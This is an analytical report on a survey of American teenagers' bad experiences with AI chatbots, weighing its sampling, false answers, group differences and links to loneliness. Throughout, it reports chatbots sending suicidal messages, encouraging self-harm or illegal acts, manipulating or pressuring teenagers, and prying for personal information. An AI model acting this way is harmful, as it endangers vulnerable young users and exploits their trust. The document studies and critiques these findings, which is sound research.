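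Of the three, only a survey covers teenagers in general, including those who never discuss suicide with a chatbot. Hinduja and Patchin's 13.0% is therefore the only figure here that could show how common the experience is, although the wording doesn't make clear what the experience was. The figure is surprisingly high compared with the keystroke records, in which 12.4% of users sought support with sadness, anxiety or loneliness. Both figures could be accurate, since the survey covered a much longer period. But suicide would then have to come up for a large share of the teenagers who confide in chatbots, unless many respondents were reporting hotline messages or dark role-play.

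Records of both sides of real conversations could show whether chatbots encourage young people to harm themselves or do dangerous things. The companies have these records, but Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had examined real conversations between young people and chatbots. OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT. That figure is based on messages from users of all ages and doesn't cover ChatGPT's replies.

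## How far the teenagers' answers can be trusted

The reliability of the 13.0% figure for suicidal messages depends on who answered the survey and whether they told the truth. Florida Atlantic University calls the 3,466 teenagers "nationally representative", but researchers use that phrase for samples they obtained in very different ways.

### What "nationally representative" can mean

In the strict sense, the phrase describes a probability sample, which is drawn at random from a list of nearly the whole population. For Pew's surveys, Ipsos uses a US Postal Service address file that covers between the low 90s and 98% of the population, according to the Pew Research Center. Ipsos gives households without internet access a connection and, if necessary, a device. It invites homes at random, so spending more time online doesn't make a family more likely to be invited.

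Many people invited to join a probability sample refuse, and those who accept may differ from those who don't. Researchers correct for some of this by giving more weight to answers from groups that are too small in the sample. The people in the sample may also want a reward. RAND's panel, which McBain and colleagues used for their survey on mental health advice, pays its members, but nobody can join such a panel just by signing up.

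In the looser sense, "nationally representative" describes an opt-in sample that matches the population on a few characteristics. A company invites people who have signed up to take surveys and sets a quota for each group, such as 15-year-olds or teenagers in the South. Once a quota is full, the company turns away anyone else in that group.

Quotas make a sample match the country on the traits they cover, but leave everything else to chance or self-selection. Two white 15-year-old boys in Ohio count equally towards the quotas, even if one talks to Character.AI every evening and the other plays football. If boys like the first are more likely to be on a survey panel, or to finish a questionnaire about life online, the sample will contain too many of them. This is a particular risk for a survey of chatbot use, because teenagers' use of chatbots may be related to whether they end up in the sample.

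Other researchers describe such samples more modestly. *Online e-Cigarette Retailers' Use of Price Incentives and Product Features* reports a survey of people aged 13 to 24 from online panels, with quotas to match the census on sex, race and ethnicity. Its researchers call this a "convenience sample". They also discarded responses from anyone who finished in less than half the median time.

### How Hinduja and Patchin recruited teenagers

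Hinduja and Patchin described their recruitment in the paper on their 2023 cyberbullying survey. A marketing research firm sent email invitations. Of the people it sampled, 51% met the criteria for age, race, gender and region, and 15% of these completed the survey. Parents gave consent, and the teenagers agreed to take part. The questionnaire took 23 minutes on average.

These percentages imply that the firm sampled about 65,000 people to get 5,005 completed surveys (5,005 ÷ 0.15 ÷ 0.51). The paper doesn't explain where the email addresses came from, but the sample was almost certainly opt-in, because no list of addresses covers nearly all American teenagers or their parents. The sample could be heavily biased, since 85% of the eligible people did not complete the survey, although the low completion rate doesn't prove that it was.

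The paper gives some reason to doubt how well the quotas worked. Of the 2,697 cyberbullied teenagers it analyzed, 9.6% were Hispanic, whereas about a quarter of American children are. If a quarter of the full sample had been Hispanic, only about 21% of the Hispanic teenagers would have been cyberbullied, compared with about 65% of everyone else. More likely, the sample had too few Hispanic teenagers. Some may also have called themselves white or multiracial, because the question listed Hispanic alongside the races. The survey was also limited to English speakers.

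Much less is public about the 2025 survey. The Cyberbullying Research Center says it included English and Spanish speakers and used quotas for age, race, gender and region. The university's release doesn't name a recruitment firm, give a completion rate or mention any check for false answers.

Publications on other subjects offer clues to how the teenagers were invited to take the survey. *Study Finds Teen 'Sexting' Surge, Warns of Sextortion, Privacy Risks* (Galoustian, 2026) describes a paper by Hinduja and Patchin on teenagers who exchange sexual images. That paper also has a sample of 3,466, and Galoustian writes that it used the same methodology as their 2019 survey. A table of Hinduja and Patchin's studies, *cyberbullying research in review*, lists the 2019 survey as an email survey. The 2025 survey therefore probably used email invitations too, though "the same methodology" could refer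 mainly to the questions.

Dolan (2026), in *New sexting study reveals an "alarming" reality for teens*, dates the sexting sample to 2025, so both papers almost certainly use the same survey. If so, the same teenagers answered questions about sexting, chatbots and cyberbullying. According to the Cyberbullying Research Center's *Sextortion and Teen Suicide*, the survey also covered suicidal thoughts and sextortion (threatening to share someone's sexual images). The questionnaire's length is not public, but with that many topics it was probably long, and people get careless in long questionnaires.

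### People who answer falsely for money or for fun

Opt-in surveys attract bogus respondents, who make no effort to answer truthfully and often want to collect a reward quickly. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a Pew test of how common these respondents are. In November 2024, Pew surveyed 11,114 American adults from opt-in sources and included four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no.

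| Claim | Answered yes |
|---|---|
| Had visited the International Space Station | 10% |
| Had received payments from an agency that closed in 1920 | 9% |
| Had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, of which only two were ever built | 8% |
| Used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Pew had invented | 6% |
| At least one of these | 18% |

Pew also looked for respondents who answered yes to most questions. It found that 7% said yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary yes-or-no questions. In a similar Pew study from 2023, 8% of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions, many of which asked about uncommon characteristics. In samples recruited at random, 1% to 2% did.

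When Pew removed everyone who had fallen for a trap question, the share who said yes to at least 10 of the 15 fell from 7% to 1%. Researchers commonly check for people who finish too fast or always choose the same answer, but these checks miss most bogus respondents. Hinduja and Patchin don't mention even these checks in the methods section of their 2023 paper.

Pew studied adults, and no equivalent figure exists for Hinduja and Patchin's teenagers. It can't be estimated from the age pattern among adults either. Respondents who said they were 18 to 29 agreed with at least 10 questions more often than average (10%), but Mercer warns that bogus respondents tend to claim to be young, so some of them may be older. The same could happen in a survey of teenagers, because an adult who wants the reward can invent a 14-year-old, consent as the parent and then answer as the child.

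Even without a reward, teenagers may give ridiculous answers because they find them funny. In *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders* (2014), the education researcher Joseph Robinson-Cimpian studied young people who give extreme and probably false answers to several questions. He used questionnaires from 11,829 high school students to test how accounting for these students changed estimates of the gaps between groups, such as students with and without a physical disability. The estimates were very sensitive to a small number of suspicious questionnaires.

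Joke answers can easily distort survey results about small groups, and just as easily those about rare experiences. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 students have a certain disability and 10 others claim it as a joke. A third of the students who report the disability are then joking, and if they also claim to take every drug on the list, disabled students will seem to have a serious drug problem.

Screening out suspicious answers can also remove true ones, because some true answers are unusual. A program that counts rare answers could flag a 16-year-old who really does have two children as a joker. Removing her would make the sample more ordinary than the population, and teenagers with unusual lives may be the most likely to have had bad experiences. Mercer similarly says that trap questions can confuse adults who are answering honestly.

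### Two illustrations

Each calculation below uses an invented error rate to show how much one kind of false answer could affect the results. These rates are not estimates of how many teenagers lied. The calculations assume that the percentages for bad experiences are percentages of chatbot users.

In the first scenario, 7% of users say yes to everything and everyone else answers truthfully. The 7% is the share of adults in Pew's survey who said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, which is a looser test than saying yes to all of them. If 6.5% of the truthful users have received suicidal messages, the survey would report the published figure of 13% (0.07 + 0.93 × 0.065 = 0.13), twice the true rate.

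In the second, nobody says yes to everything, but people sometimes misread a question or click the wrong box. Each user who hasn't had an experience has a 3% chance of reporting it anyway, and these mistakes are independent. They add at most 3 percentage points to the result for any one question. But over 13 questions, the chance of making no mistakes is 0.97 to the 13th power, or about 67%, so about 33% of users would report at least one bad experience even if none of them had had one.

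The table works backwards from the published figures to the true rates that would have produced them.

| Reported by users | Published | True rate if 7% say yes to everything | True rate with 3% random mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncomfortable request for personal information | 32.3% | 27% | 30% |
| Felt manipulated or pressured | 23.1% | 17% | 21% |
| Encouraged to do something unethical or illegal | 18.7% | 13% | 16% |
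| Suicidal messages | 13.0% | 6% | 10% |
| A biased chatbot | 9% | 2% | 6% |
| At least one of the 13 | 47.1% | 43% | 21% |

People who say yes to everything have the largest effect on the figures for rare experiences. They barely change the total, since each of them adds only one person to it. Random mistakes affect the total more than the figures for rare experiences. Ordinary carelessness could therefore distort the 47.1% more than any other figure, and the 13.0% is among the figures that jokers and reward-seekers could distort most.

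The survey's results limit how large both kinds of error can be. Only 9% of users reported a biased chatbot, so at most 9% of users, or 5.4% of all the teenagers surveyed, can have said yes to everything. Even 7% of users looks high, because then only about 2% of truthful users would ever have found a chatbot biased.

People who said yes to everything could explain only part of why this survey found higher rates of seeking romance and emotional support than other surveys did. If they made up 5.4% of the sample, which is the limit, the true share of teenagers who had sought romance would be about 16%, not 21%, still twice the 8% in Common Sense Media's survey. The share for emotional support would fall from 30% to about 26%, more than twice Pew's 12%. Most of the difference must have another cause, such as respondents who said yes to many questions but not all, or a sample with unusually enthusiastic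 chatbot users.

Random mistakes at a rate of 3% don't fit the results well either. Most people who make a random mistake make only one, but teenagers who reported any bad experience reported at least 2.8 on average. If only 21% of users had really had a bad experience, those users would need to have had, on average, more than five of the seven listed in the abstract to produce the published percentages. The mistake rate was probably lower than 3%, and the true total closer to 47% than the last row suggests.

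The answer options the teenagers were given are also unknown. Hinduja and Patchin's 2023 survey offered "never", "once", "a few times" and "many times" for its questions about cyberbullying. If the chatbot questions used the same scale, someone clicking at random would report an experience three times out of four. But Mercer notes that inattentive people tend to pick answers near the top of a list. If "never" came first, someone who always clicked the top answer would report no bad experiences, and carelessness could make the published figures too low.

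### A check against cyberbullying figures

One way to test a sample is to look at something other surveys have measured for years, such as cyberbullying. Swif's *Cyber Bullying Statistics for 2026* (2026), from a company that sells software for managing school devices, reports that 33% of the teenagers in Hinduja and Patchin's 2025 survey had been cyberbullied in the previous 30 days, and 58% at some point in their lives. The sample size it gives, 3,466, is the same as the chatbot survey's, so these are very likely the same teenagers. ASIS International's *Fast Facts* gives matching figures of more than 30% and more than 58%.

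The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs a large national survey in high schools every two years. In 2023, 16% of students said they had been electronically bullied in the past year. Anyone bullied in the past 30 days has also been bullied in the past year, so the CDC's figure should be higher if both surveys measured the same thing, but it is half the other survey's.

But the two surveys measure different things. The CDC counts students who say they were bullied through texting, Instagram, Facebook or other social media, according to the *2025 and 2027 National Youth Risk Behavior Survey*, so students have to decide whether what happened to them was bullying. Hinduja and Patchin give a definition and have used a list of 18 acts, including mean comments, rumors and leaving someone out of a group chat. A girl whose friends started a chat without her might tick that item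 but answer no to the CDC's question. In the 2023 survey, 53% of the cyberbullied teenagers had been left out of a group chat in the previous 30 days.

It isn't clear whether the 33% came from the list or from a single question. Hinduja and Patchin's definition requires *repeated* mistreatment, which should make their figure lower, though respondents could answer "once" for each act in 2023. Their sample also included 13-year-olds, most of whom are too young for the CDC's high school survey.

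A Pew Research Center survey (2022) is a better comparison because it used a probability sample and a list of acts. It found that 46% of 1,316 teenagers had ever experienced at least one of six kinds of online harassment, 12 percentage points below the 58% in Hinduja and Patchin's survey. That gap is much smaller than the one with the CDC, even though Pew's survey was three years older and had a shorter list. Differences in definition could therefore account for most of the gap with the CDC, and the 33% is not good evidence that the 2025 sample was bad.

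The difference in trends is harder to explain by definitions. According to ASIS International, the rates in the Cyberbullying Research Center's surveys have more than doubled in a decade. The CDC's figure was about 16% in both 2021 and 2023. The CDC's latest report, *Youth Health in Focus* (2026), compares 2025 with 2015 and doesn't list electronic bullying among the highlighted problems that are getting worse. This is weak evidence against a doubling, because the highlights are only a selection, but a doubling would have been an obvious thing to include. A growing number of bogus respondents in opt-in panels could raise one series and not the other. So could a real increase in minor incidents that students don't call bullying.

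Sextortion rose even faster in Hinduja and Patchin's surveys, from 5% of teenagers in 2016 and 5.3% in 2019 to 15.4% in 2025. In this case, other sources are consistent with the rise. The Cyberbullying Research Center cites a Thorn survey in which about 21% of teenagers had experienced sextortion by 2024. It also cites a 300% increase in reports of child enticement to a national tip line between 2021 and 2023.

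The sexting results are more suspicious. Galoustian reports that 32.4% of the teenagers had received a sexual image, and that almost a third of these, or about one in ten of all the teenagers surveyed, admitted threatening someone to get what they wanted. It is hard to believe that so many American teenagers have blackmailed someone with a sexual image and would admit it in a survey. If 5% of the sample said yes to everything, they alone would account for about half of these admissions.

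People like that would also make unrelated experiences look linked, because they claim all of them. In the same survey, victims of sextortion were more than nineteen times as likely as other teenagers to have attempted suicide. Sextortion can drive a teenager to despair, and the Cyberbullying Research Center describes several who killed themselves after it. But a small group who falsely claimed both experiences would make the link look much stronger than it is.

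### The case for the survey

One of the survey's strengths is its size. If the 2,087 users were a random sample, the 13.0% figure for suicidal messages would have a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points at the 95% confidence level. With the roughly 930 users in Pew's survey, the margin would be about 2.2 points. A large sample also makes it possible to study small groups. But it reduces only random error, and doesn't correct for a recruitment method that attracts an unrepresentative group.

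The answers suggest that most teenagers read the questions. Among users, reports of bad experiences ranged from 9% for bias to 32% for uncomfortable requests, and reasons for use ranged from 35% for romance to 85% for entertainment. If most teenagers had clicked at random, these percentages would have been much closer together. Pew's results for adults also suggest that most respondents read the questions, since 82% avoided every trap.

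The share of teenagers in the survey who had ever used a chatbot (60%) is also close to Pew's figure (64%). That is good evidence that the sample was not wildly unusual, but it doesn't show that the figures on rare and serious behavior are reliable, because a few false answers would distort those much more. If 5% of the sample had said yes to everything, the true share of chatbot users would be 58%, and nobody would notice the difference. The same 5% could make up more than half of the teenagers who reported suicidal messages.

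Anonymity helps with embarrassing subjects. A boy may be more willing to admit that he had a virtual girlfriend if nobody can connect the answer to him. Pew found that adults who refused to give their name and address answered more honestly than those who agreed, which suggests that anonymity doesn't attract people who want to lie. Among those who refused, 3% said yes to at least 10 of the 15 questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed.

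Even in an anonymous survey, some teenagers will hide things. Dolan gives embarrassment and fear as reasons the sexting figures could be too low, and both apply to chatbots. A girl who has told nobody that a chatbot talked to her about suicide may not want to report it in a survey, especially if the parent who gave consent a minute earlier is still in the room. Others may have forgotten an incident from a year ago. If a third of the teenagers who had sought romance kept it to themselves and nobody else answered falsely, the true share of users would be over 50%, not the reported 35%.

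False denials and false claims can cancel out, but when an experience is rare, more people can falsely claim it than falsely deny it. Suppose that 6 of every 100 users have received suicidal messages. If 3% of the other 94 falsely said they had, they would add nearly 3 false reports, and almost half of the 6 would have to deny it to balance them. The two kinds of error are more evenly matched for romance, where the true share is probably higher. The survey's figures for suicide, self-harm and dangerous encouragement are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, though the size of the error can't be judged without knowing how the 2025 survey recruited its teenagers and screened their answers.

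## Which teenagers reported the most bad experiences

Boys, white teenagers, heterosexual teenagers and 13-year-olds reported higher rates of most bad experiences in Hinduja and Patchin's survey, according to the abstract reprinted by Neuroscience News. The 13-year-olds reported particularly high rates of some of the most serious ones, which Florida Atlantic University lists as uncomfortable requests for personal information, pressure to reveal secrets, and encouragement of unethical, illegal or risky behavior, self-harm and suicidal thoughts.

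No available account gives percentages for these groups, so the differences could be large or small. With about 1,040 boys and 1,040 girls among the users, even a difference between 25% and 21% in the share who felt manipulated would be statistically significant.

The same groups had the highest rates on most of the 13 items. This pattern is also weaker evidence of group differences than it seems, because teenagers who reported any bad experience tended to report several. If slightly more of those teenagers were boys, boys would have higher rates on many items at once.

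### How much each group used chatbots

Boys were more likely than girls to have used a chatbot, and more likely to report each reason for using one. More use creates more chances for something to go wrong, so this could explain some of the difference in bad experiences. If the rates are percentages of all boys and all girls, more boys trying chatbots would alone raise the boys' rates, but if they are percentages of users, only heavier or riskier use would.

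How much teenagers used chatbots doesn't easily explain the other differences. Hinduja and Patchin found no meaningful difference in use by age or sexual orientation. The finding on age is plausible, since NPR reports that nearly three quarters of children have used a chatbot by age 13. White, Black and multiracial teenagers all used chatbots more than Hispanic teenagers, but white teenagers generally reported more bad experiences than other racial groups.

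### What other surveys found

In Hinduja and Patchin's survey, boys were more likely than girls to use chatbots for emotional support. McBain and colleagues at RAND found that among 12- to 21-year-olds, females were more likely than males to use them for mental health advice. After adjusting for other characteristics, they found that the odds of having sought such advice (the share who had, divided by the share who had not) were 2.10 times as high for females as for males. Since 19.2% of the whole sample had sought advice, that means roughly 14% of males and 25% of females had. The odds were also 3.65 times as high at ages 18 to 21 as at 12 to 14.

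The RAND result doesn't directly contradict the pattern, because girls could confide in chatbots more often and still have fewer bad experiences. But it casts doubt on the finding that boys seek more emotional support. Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI* also reports little difference in what boys and girls use chatbots for.

The closest comparison for bad experiences is the March 2026 survey in Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Of the 823 chatbot users aged 9 to 17 in that survey, 17% said a chatbot had said or shown them something that wasn't okay or wasn't meant for someone their age. The share was 16% at ages 9 to 12, 13% at 13 to 15 and 21% at 16 and 17. It did not differ statistically significantly by sex or race.

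The survey included so few users that it could have missed a modest difference. After allowing for the weighting, the gap between boys and girls would have to be about seven percentage points to be statistically significant. The age groups were even smaller, so even the gap between 13% and 21% could be due to chance, and the published results don't separate 13-year-olds from 14- and 15-year-olds. But the question's wording should have raised the figures for younger teenagers, because more material is unsuitable for them. The survey therefore doesn't support the idea that younger teenagers have more bad experiences, though it can't rule it out.

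### The result on sexual orientation

Hinduja and Patchin call it counterintuitive that heterosexual teenagers reported more bad experiences, because earlier research found greater online risk among LGBTQ+ youth. *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth* (Shekarchi, Eleuteri and colleagues, 2026) describes one such study, in which 173 people aged 13 to 21, about half of them LGBTQ+, uploaded their Instagram messages and flagged the risky ones. The LGBTQ+ participants reported more severe risks, including more sexual and self-harm content.

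Those were private messages on a social network, where people can single out a gay teenager for abuse. A chatbot often has no information about a user's sexual orientation, so the earlier finding may not apply to chatbots.

The difference between boys and girls may also partly explain this result. American girls are more likely than boys to call themselves bisexual, so the heterosexual group probably contained a higher proportion of boys. Suppose 30% of boys and 20% of girls have a certain bad experience, whatever their orientation. If boys make up 55% of heterosexual teenagers and 30% of LGBTQ+ teenagers, the groups' rates will be 25.5% and 23% respectively, even though orientation makes no difference. The abstract mentions only chi-squared tests, which don't correct for the different proportions of boys unless researchers run them separately for boys and girls.

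Some LGBTQ+ teenagers may have described themselves as heterosexual, particularly if a parent was nearby. This would make the two groups look more alike. It could reverse the difference between them only if those teenagers had far more bad experiences than those who answered openly, because they would be a small part of the heterosexual group.

In their November 2026 review, Shekarchi and colleagues write that the results of Hinduja and Patchin's survey underscore the need for safety measures that account for the "heightened vulnerability of LGBTQ+ young people in digital spaces". They don't mention that heterosexual teenagers in the survey reported more bad experiences, so a reader would probably assume the opposite.

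The review's concern could still be justified, because a message about suicide may do more damage to someone who is already depressed, and LGBTQ+ youth have higher rates of depression and suicidal thoughts. But the survey's figures don't support that concern, because they show only how many teenagers reported an experience, not how badly it affected them.

### Four possible explanations

Each of these explanations makes predictions that researchers could check.

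| Explanation | What it predicts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Younger teenagers are more trusting | Rates fall gradually from 13 to 17 | Rates for each year of age, and logs showing how much teenagers confide |
| Groups use different apps or ask for different things | Gaps shrink among teenagers who use the same app equally often for the same purposes | Logs of both sides of conversations, and results adjusted for app, purpose and amount of use |
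| Groups differ in what they notice or call manipulation | Gaps are larger for feelings, such as pressure, than for events, such as receiving a message about suicide | Ratings of identical conversations by teenagers from every group |
| False answers are more common in some groups | Gaps are similar for most items, and shrink when researchers remove suspicious answers | Trap questions, and a check on teenagers who reported every experience |

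### Trust and age

Hinduja says in the university's release that adolescents are still developing critical thinking and a sense of identity, which makes them more likely to trust a chatbot and act on its replies. He is describing adolescents in general, but Neuroscience News uses the same reasoning to explain the higher rates among 13-year-olds. Younger teenagers in Common Sense Media's 2025 survey were more likely than older ones to trust AI companions' advice, according to MediaPost's *Controversial AI Companions Already Popular Among Teens, Report Says*.

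However, trust better explains why a 13-year-old might follow bad advice than why a chatbot would give more of it. A trusting teenager should also be less likely to feel manipulated, or uncomfortable when a chatbot asks a personal question. Trust could still lead to more bad experiences if it leads to longer and more private conversations, because a girl who tells a chatbot about a fight with her mother gives it more to ask about than one who only wants help with fractions.

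If 13-year-olds reported more bad experiences because they are more trusting, 14-year-olds should have reported nearly as many, since skepticism develops gradually. The release compares 13-year-olds with "older age groups" but doesn't give separate results for 14-year-olds. Even if trust explains the age difference, it doesn't explain why boys, white teenagers and heterosexual teenagers reported more bad experiences.

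### Different apps and requests

In the keystroke records studied by Maheux and colleagues, romantic and sexual role-play made up a larger share of younger users' activity than of older users'. The Jed Foundation found that middle school students were more likely than high school students to use AI when sad, stressed or lonely, although high school students used it more overall. Both results suggest that 13-year-olds have riskier conversations than older teenagers. But in Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 48% of AI users aged 16 and 17 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 39% of those aged 13 to 15.

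This explanation is more promising for boys. In Hinduja and Patchin's survey, boys were more likely than girls to give each reason for using chatbots. In the March 2026 survey, 94% of boys and 80% of girls who used AI had used it for fun. If boys spend more time on violent adventures or on trying to make a chatbot say something outrageous, they will see more replies that encourage illegal or risky acts. But the March survey found no significant difference between boys and girls in discussing feelings or practicing conversations, so it doesn't suggest that boys have more intimate conversations.

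Racial groups do use different apps. *Pew Research reveals significant racial gaps in teen AI chatbot usage* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Black teenagers were about twice as likely as white teenagers to use Gemini and Meta AI. Black teenagers were also more likely to use chatbots for personal conversations. In Pew Research Center's survey, 21% of them had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with about one in ten white or Hispanic teenagers, and 22% had used them for casual conversation, compared with 14% of white teenagers. If personal conversations were the main source of bad experiences, Black teenagers should have reported more bad experiences than white teenagers did.

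Income doesn't help explain this either. Gizmodo reports that Character.AI was more popular among teenagers from lower- and middle-income households, while ChatGPT use was more common in higher-income ones. White families have higher incomes on average than Black or Hispanic families, so white teenagers probably don't use Character.AI more.

Hinduja and Patchin could use their existing data to compare boys and girls who used chatbots equally often and for the same reasons. If the gap in reported bad experiences disappeared, differences in use might explain it. But the gap could also disappear if false answers had caused it, because teenagers who say yes to everything would also report every reason for use. Chatbot logs would distinguish between these explanations by showing what teenagers actually did.

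### What teenagers notice

Two teenagers can receive the same message and answer the survey differently. For example, an AI companion might ask why they are leaving so soon, and only one of them might feel pressured. Groups of teenagers could also differ in how readily they notice such tactics or in whether they consider them manipulation.

This probably can't explain the whole age difference. The 13-year-olds reported more uncomfortable requests, and whether a request is uncomfortable depends heavily on how a teenager feels. But they also reported more encouragement of illegal acts and self-harm. Teenagers have to judge what counts as encouragement too, but there is usually less room for disagreement about that.

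It is also hard to predict which groups would notice more. In Common Sense Media's survey, 25% of boys and 15% of girls said they knew a lot about how AI works, but boys were no better at identifying which statements about AI were true. A boy who thinks he understands chatbots might be quick to accuse one of manipulation, or might assume that none could manipulate him. A gay teenager who has faced abuse online might recognize pressure sooner, or might consider a pushy chatbot too trivial to mention.

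Researchers could measure this by showing the same conversations to a large sample of teenagers and asking whether the chatbot was manipulative. If boys and 13-year-olds said yes more often, some of the difference in the survey would come from how they judge a chatbot's behavior rather than how often they encounter manipulation.

### False answers

Of the four explanations, only false answers could easily produce the whole pattern, because the same people could belong to all four groups. Many questionnaires list male, white, heterosexual and the youngest age first. Someone who always clicked the top answer on such a form would be recorded as a white, heterosexual, 13-year-old boy. But the order of the answers in this survey is unknown, and this person would report bad experiences only if the top answer to those questions meant yes.

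A small number of false answers could create a noticeable difference. Suppose a fifth of the users, about 417 teenagers, were 13, and 10% of users of every age had really received suicidal messages. If 20 of the 13-year-olds answered yes to everything regardless of their experience, the reported rate for that age would rise to about 14%. Those 20 could also raise the rates for boys, white teenagers and heterosexual teenagers, but by less, because those groups are larger.

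Some false answers would push the results the other way. Teenagers who give outrageous answers for fun may also claim an unusual identity. If they pretended to be gay or bisexual, LGBTQ+ teenagers would seem to have more bad experiences, but the survey found the opposite.

Boys reported each reason for use, and most bad experiences, more often. Either false answers or heavier use by boys would produce this pattern, and there is no direct evidence that boys, or any of the other three groups, answered less truthfully.

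If the survey included no trap questions, Hinduja and Patchin could still repeat the comparisons without the teenagers who reported all 13 bad experiences. This would not give the correct rates, because some of those teenagers may have been telling the truth, but it would show whether the differences between groups depend on a small number of extreme questionnaires. If the differences remained, false answers would be a less likely explanation, and differences in how teenagers use chatbots would deserve more attention.

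## Whether chatbot use leaves teenagers worse off

Getting bad advice from a chatbot, being upset by it, acting on it and suffering lasting damage are different things, and a survey that measures one doesn't measure the others. Suppose a chatbot advises a girl to lose weight by skipping meals. She may be upset, or she may laugh and close the app. She may also skip lunch for a week, and if the dieting turns into an eating disorder, the damage could last for years. If she welcomes the advice, she can come to serious harm without the chatbot ever upsetting her.

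Hinduja and Patchin's survey, as reported, measured exposure. It may also have measured distress, because a few items include a feeling, such as discomfort at a personal question or a sense of being manipulated. But the published accounts don't show how strong those feelings were, how long they lasted, how many teenagers acted on a chatbot's reply, or how they were doing months later.

### The argument from 47.1%

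Hinduja and Patchin argue for better safeguards on the grounds that nearly half of users have had at least one of the 13 bad experiences and that these experiences are harms. If both claims are true, existing safeguards fall short.

The first premise depends on how truthfully the teenagers answered, but the argument would be nearly as strong if the true figure were 30%.

The second premise is much weaker, because the list ranges from an unwelcome question to messages about suicide. A boy who disliked being asked where he lives counts as much toward the 47.1% as a boy whom a chatbot urged to hurt himself. At least 18.7% of users reported one of the four most dangerous items, which concern illegal or unethical acts, risky behavior, self-harm and suicide. The rest of the 47.1%, or 28.4% of users, may have reported only other items, such as bias or dishonesty. If so, 60% of the teenagers counted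 in the headline figure had none of the most dangerous experiences.

However, a safeguard can fail before anyone is injured. A pharmacist who gives a child the wrong pills has made a serious mistake even if a parent notices before the child takes any. Similarly, a chatbot that encourages a 13-year-old to cut herself has failed even if she ignores it. So the argument doesn't depend on every experience having been harmful, as long as a working safeguard would have prevented the replies.

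That is clearly true of encouragement to self-harm. It isn't true of a question that checks a user's age, or of a crisis message that a teenager reported as exposure to suicidal messages, because in those cases the safeguard worked. This version of the argument is therefore stronger, but it is supported by the 15.2% of users who reported that a chatbot encouraged risky behavior rather than by the whole 47.1%. Even if half of them were joking or mistaken, that would leave about one user in 13, which is a lot for a product used by millions of teenagers. The survey probably dates from May 2025, though, so it reflects the safeguards in place then.

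### The October 2026 surveys

To find out whether teenagers who use chatbots are worse off, researchers have to measure both how they are doing and what they use. In October 2026, NPR reported together on two new surveys, one by Common Sense Media on how much young people use AI and one by the Jed Foundation. The reported links with mental health came only from the Jed Foundation survey.

The Jed Foundation (2026) surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. The students came from 21 schools and school districts enrolled in the foundation's programs, and these may not be typical of American schools. In the preliminary results, nearly a third of students used AI for advice on relationships or problems, and more than one in ten talked to it for companionship.

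Students who used AI for emotional support or when they felt bad were more likely to have poor mental health. They were also lonelier and had more of a history of suicidal thoughts and behaviors. Neither the foundation's announcement nor NPR's story gives the size of these differences. Some students may have had suicidal thoughts before they ever used a chatbot, so that history is hard to attribute to chatbots. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data don't show whether AI use contributes to poor mental health or whether students in distress are more likely to turn to AI.

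A larger Canadian survey does give numbers. University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* describes answers from 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4 to 12. Of these, 8,408 had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or for advice about relationships. By the study's criteria, 57.7% of them had serious emotional problems, against 29.2% of the other students. Those percentages work out to roughly these numbers of students:

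| | Serious emotional problems | No serious emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Turned to AI for emotional support | 4,850 | 3,560 |
| Did not | 9,160 | 22,200 |

The rows show that students who turned to AI were about twice as likely as the others to have serious problems. The columns show that students with serious problems were about two and a half times as likely as the others to have turned to AI (35% against 14%). Both comparisons use the same four numbers, but the first makes AI look like a cause of distress and the second like a response to it.

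The researchers also compared students who were similar in other ways, including how lonely they were, how much they felt they mattered to others and how much they used AI for schoolwork. The gap was much smaller, but serious problems were still 26% more common among those who turned to AI. This doesn't settle the question either, because the survey can't show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. If loneliness led students to chatbots, it makes sense to compare equally lonely students, and most of the original gap had little to do with AI. But if chatbots made some students lonely, comparing equally lonely students hid part of the harm the researchers were looking for.

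### Why the direction is unclear

There are at least four possible explanations for the link between loneliness and chatbot use. Lonely teenagers may seek out chatbots, for example a boy who has changed schools and has nobody to eat lunch with. Chatbots may make teenagers lonelier, for example if the boy talks to a character every evening and stops accepting awkward invitations from classmates. Loneliness and chatbot use may also increase each other. Finally, something else, such as bullying, could cause both.

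The first explanation is probably at least partly right. In the survey of 13- to 24-year-olds by Surgo Health and the Jed Foundation, respondents were two to three times as likely to have used AI for their mental health if their caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or if they didn't know that they could get professional help. Only about 160 respondents had used AI that way, and 65% of them said they had nobody they trusted to confide in. Kim and colleagues found that a chatbot that claims to care appealed most to young people with poorer family relationships and more anxiety.

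This doesn't rule out the other explanations. Anne Maheux, who led the keystroke study, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest the link might go both ways. Her team can't test this with its records, because they contain what young people typed but not how they were doing. Maheux and colleagues call for research that combines both kinds of data.

### Adults followed for a year

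Researchers can learn more about whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or the reverse by surveying the same people repeatedly and checking which changed first. Both year-long studies described here followed adults.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) studied more than 2,000 people in four Western countries. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected later. Folk and Dunn take this as initial evidence for both directions, but urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. The link from chatbot use to loneliness also calls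 for caution because it was not significant with the broader measure, which is more stable.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it intensively at the start tended to be using it intensively a year later, and those who used it more at that point had lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. Earlier use had no direct link with later well-being. Its only link was an indirect one through continued use, and that was tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's scores are spread.)

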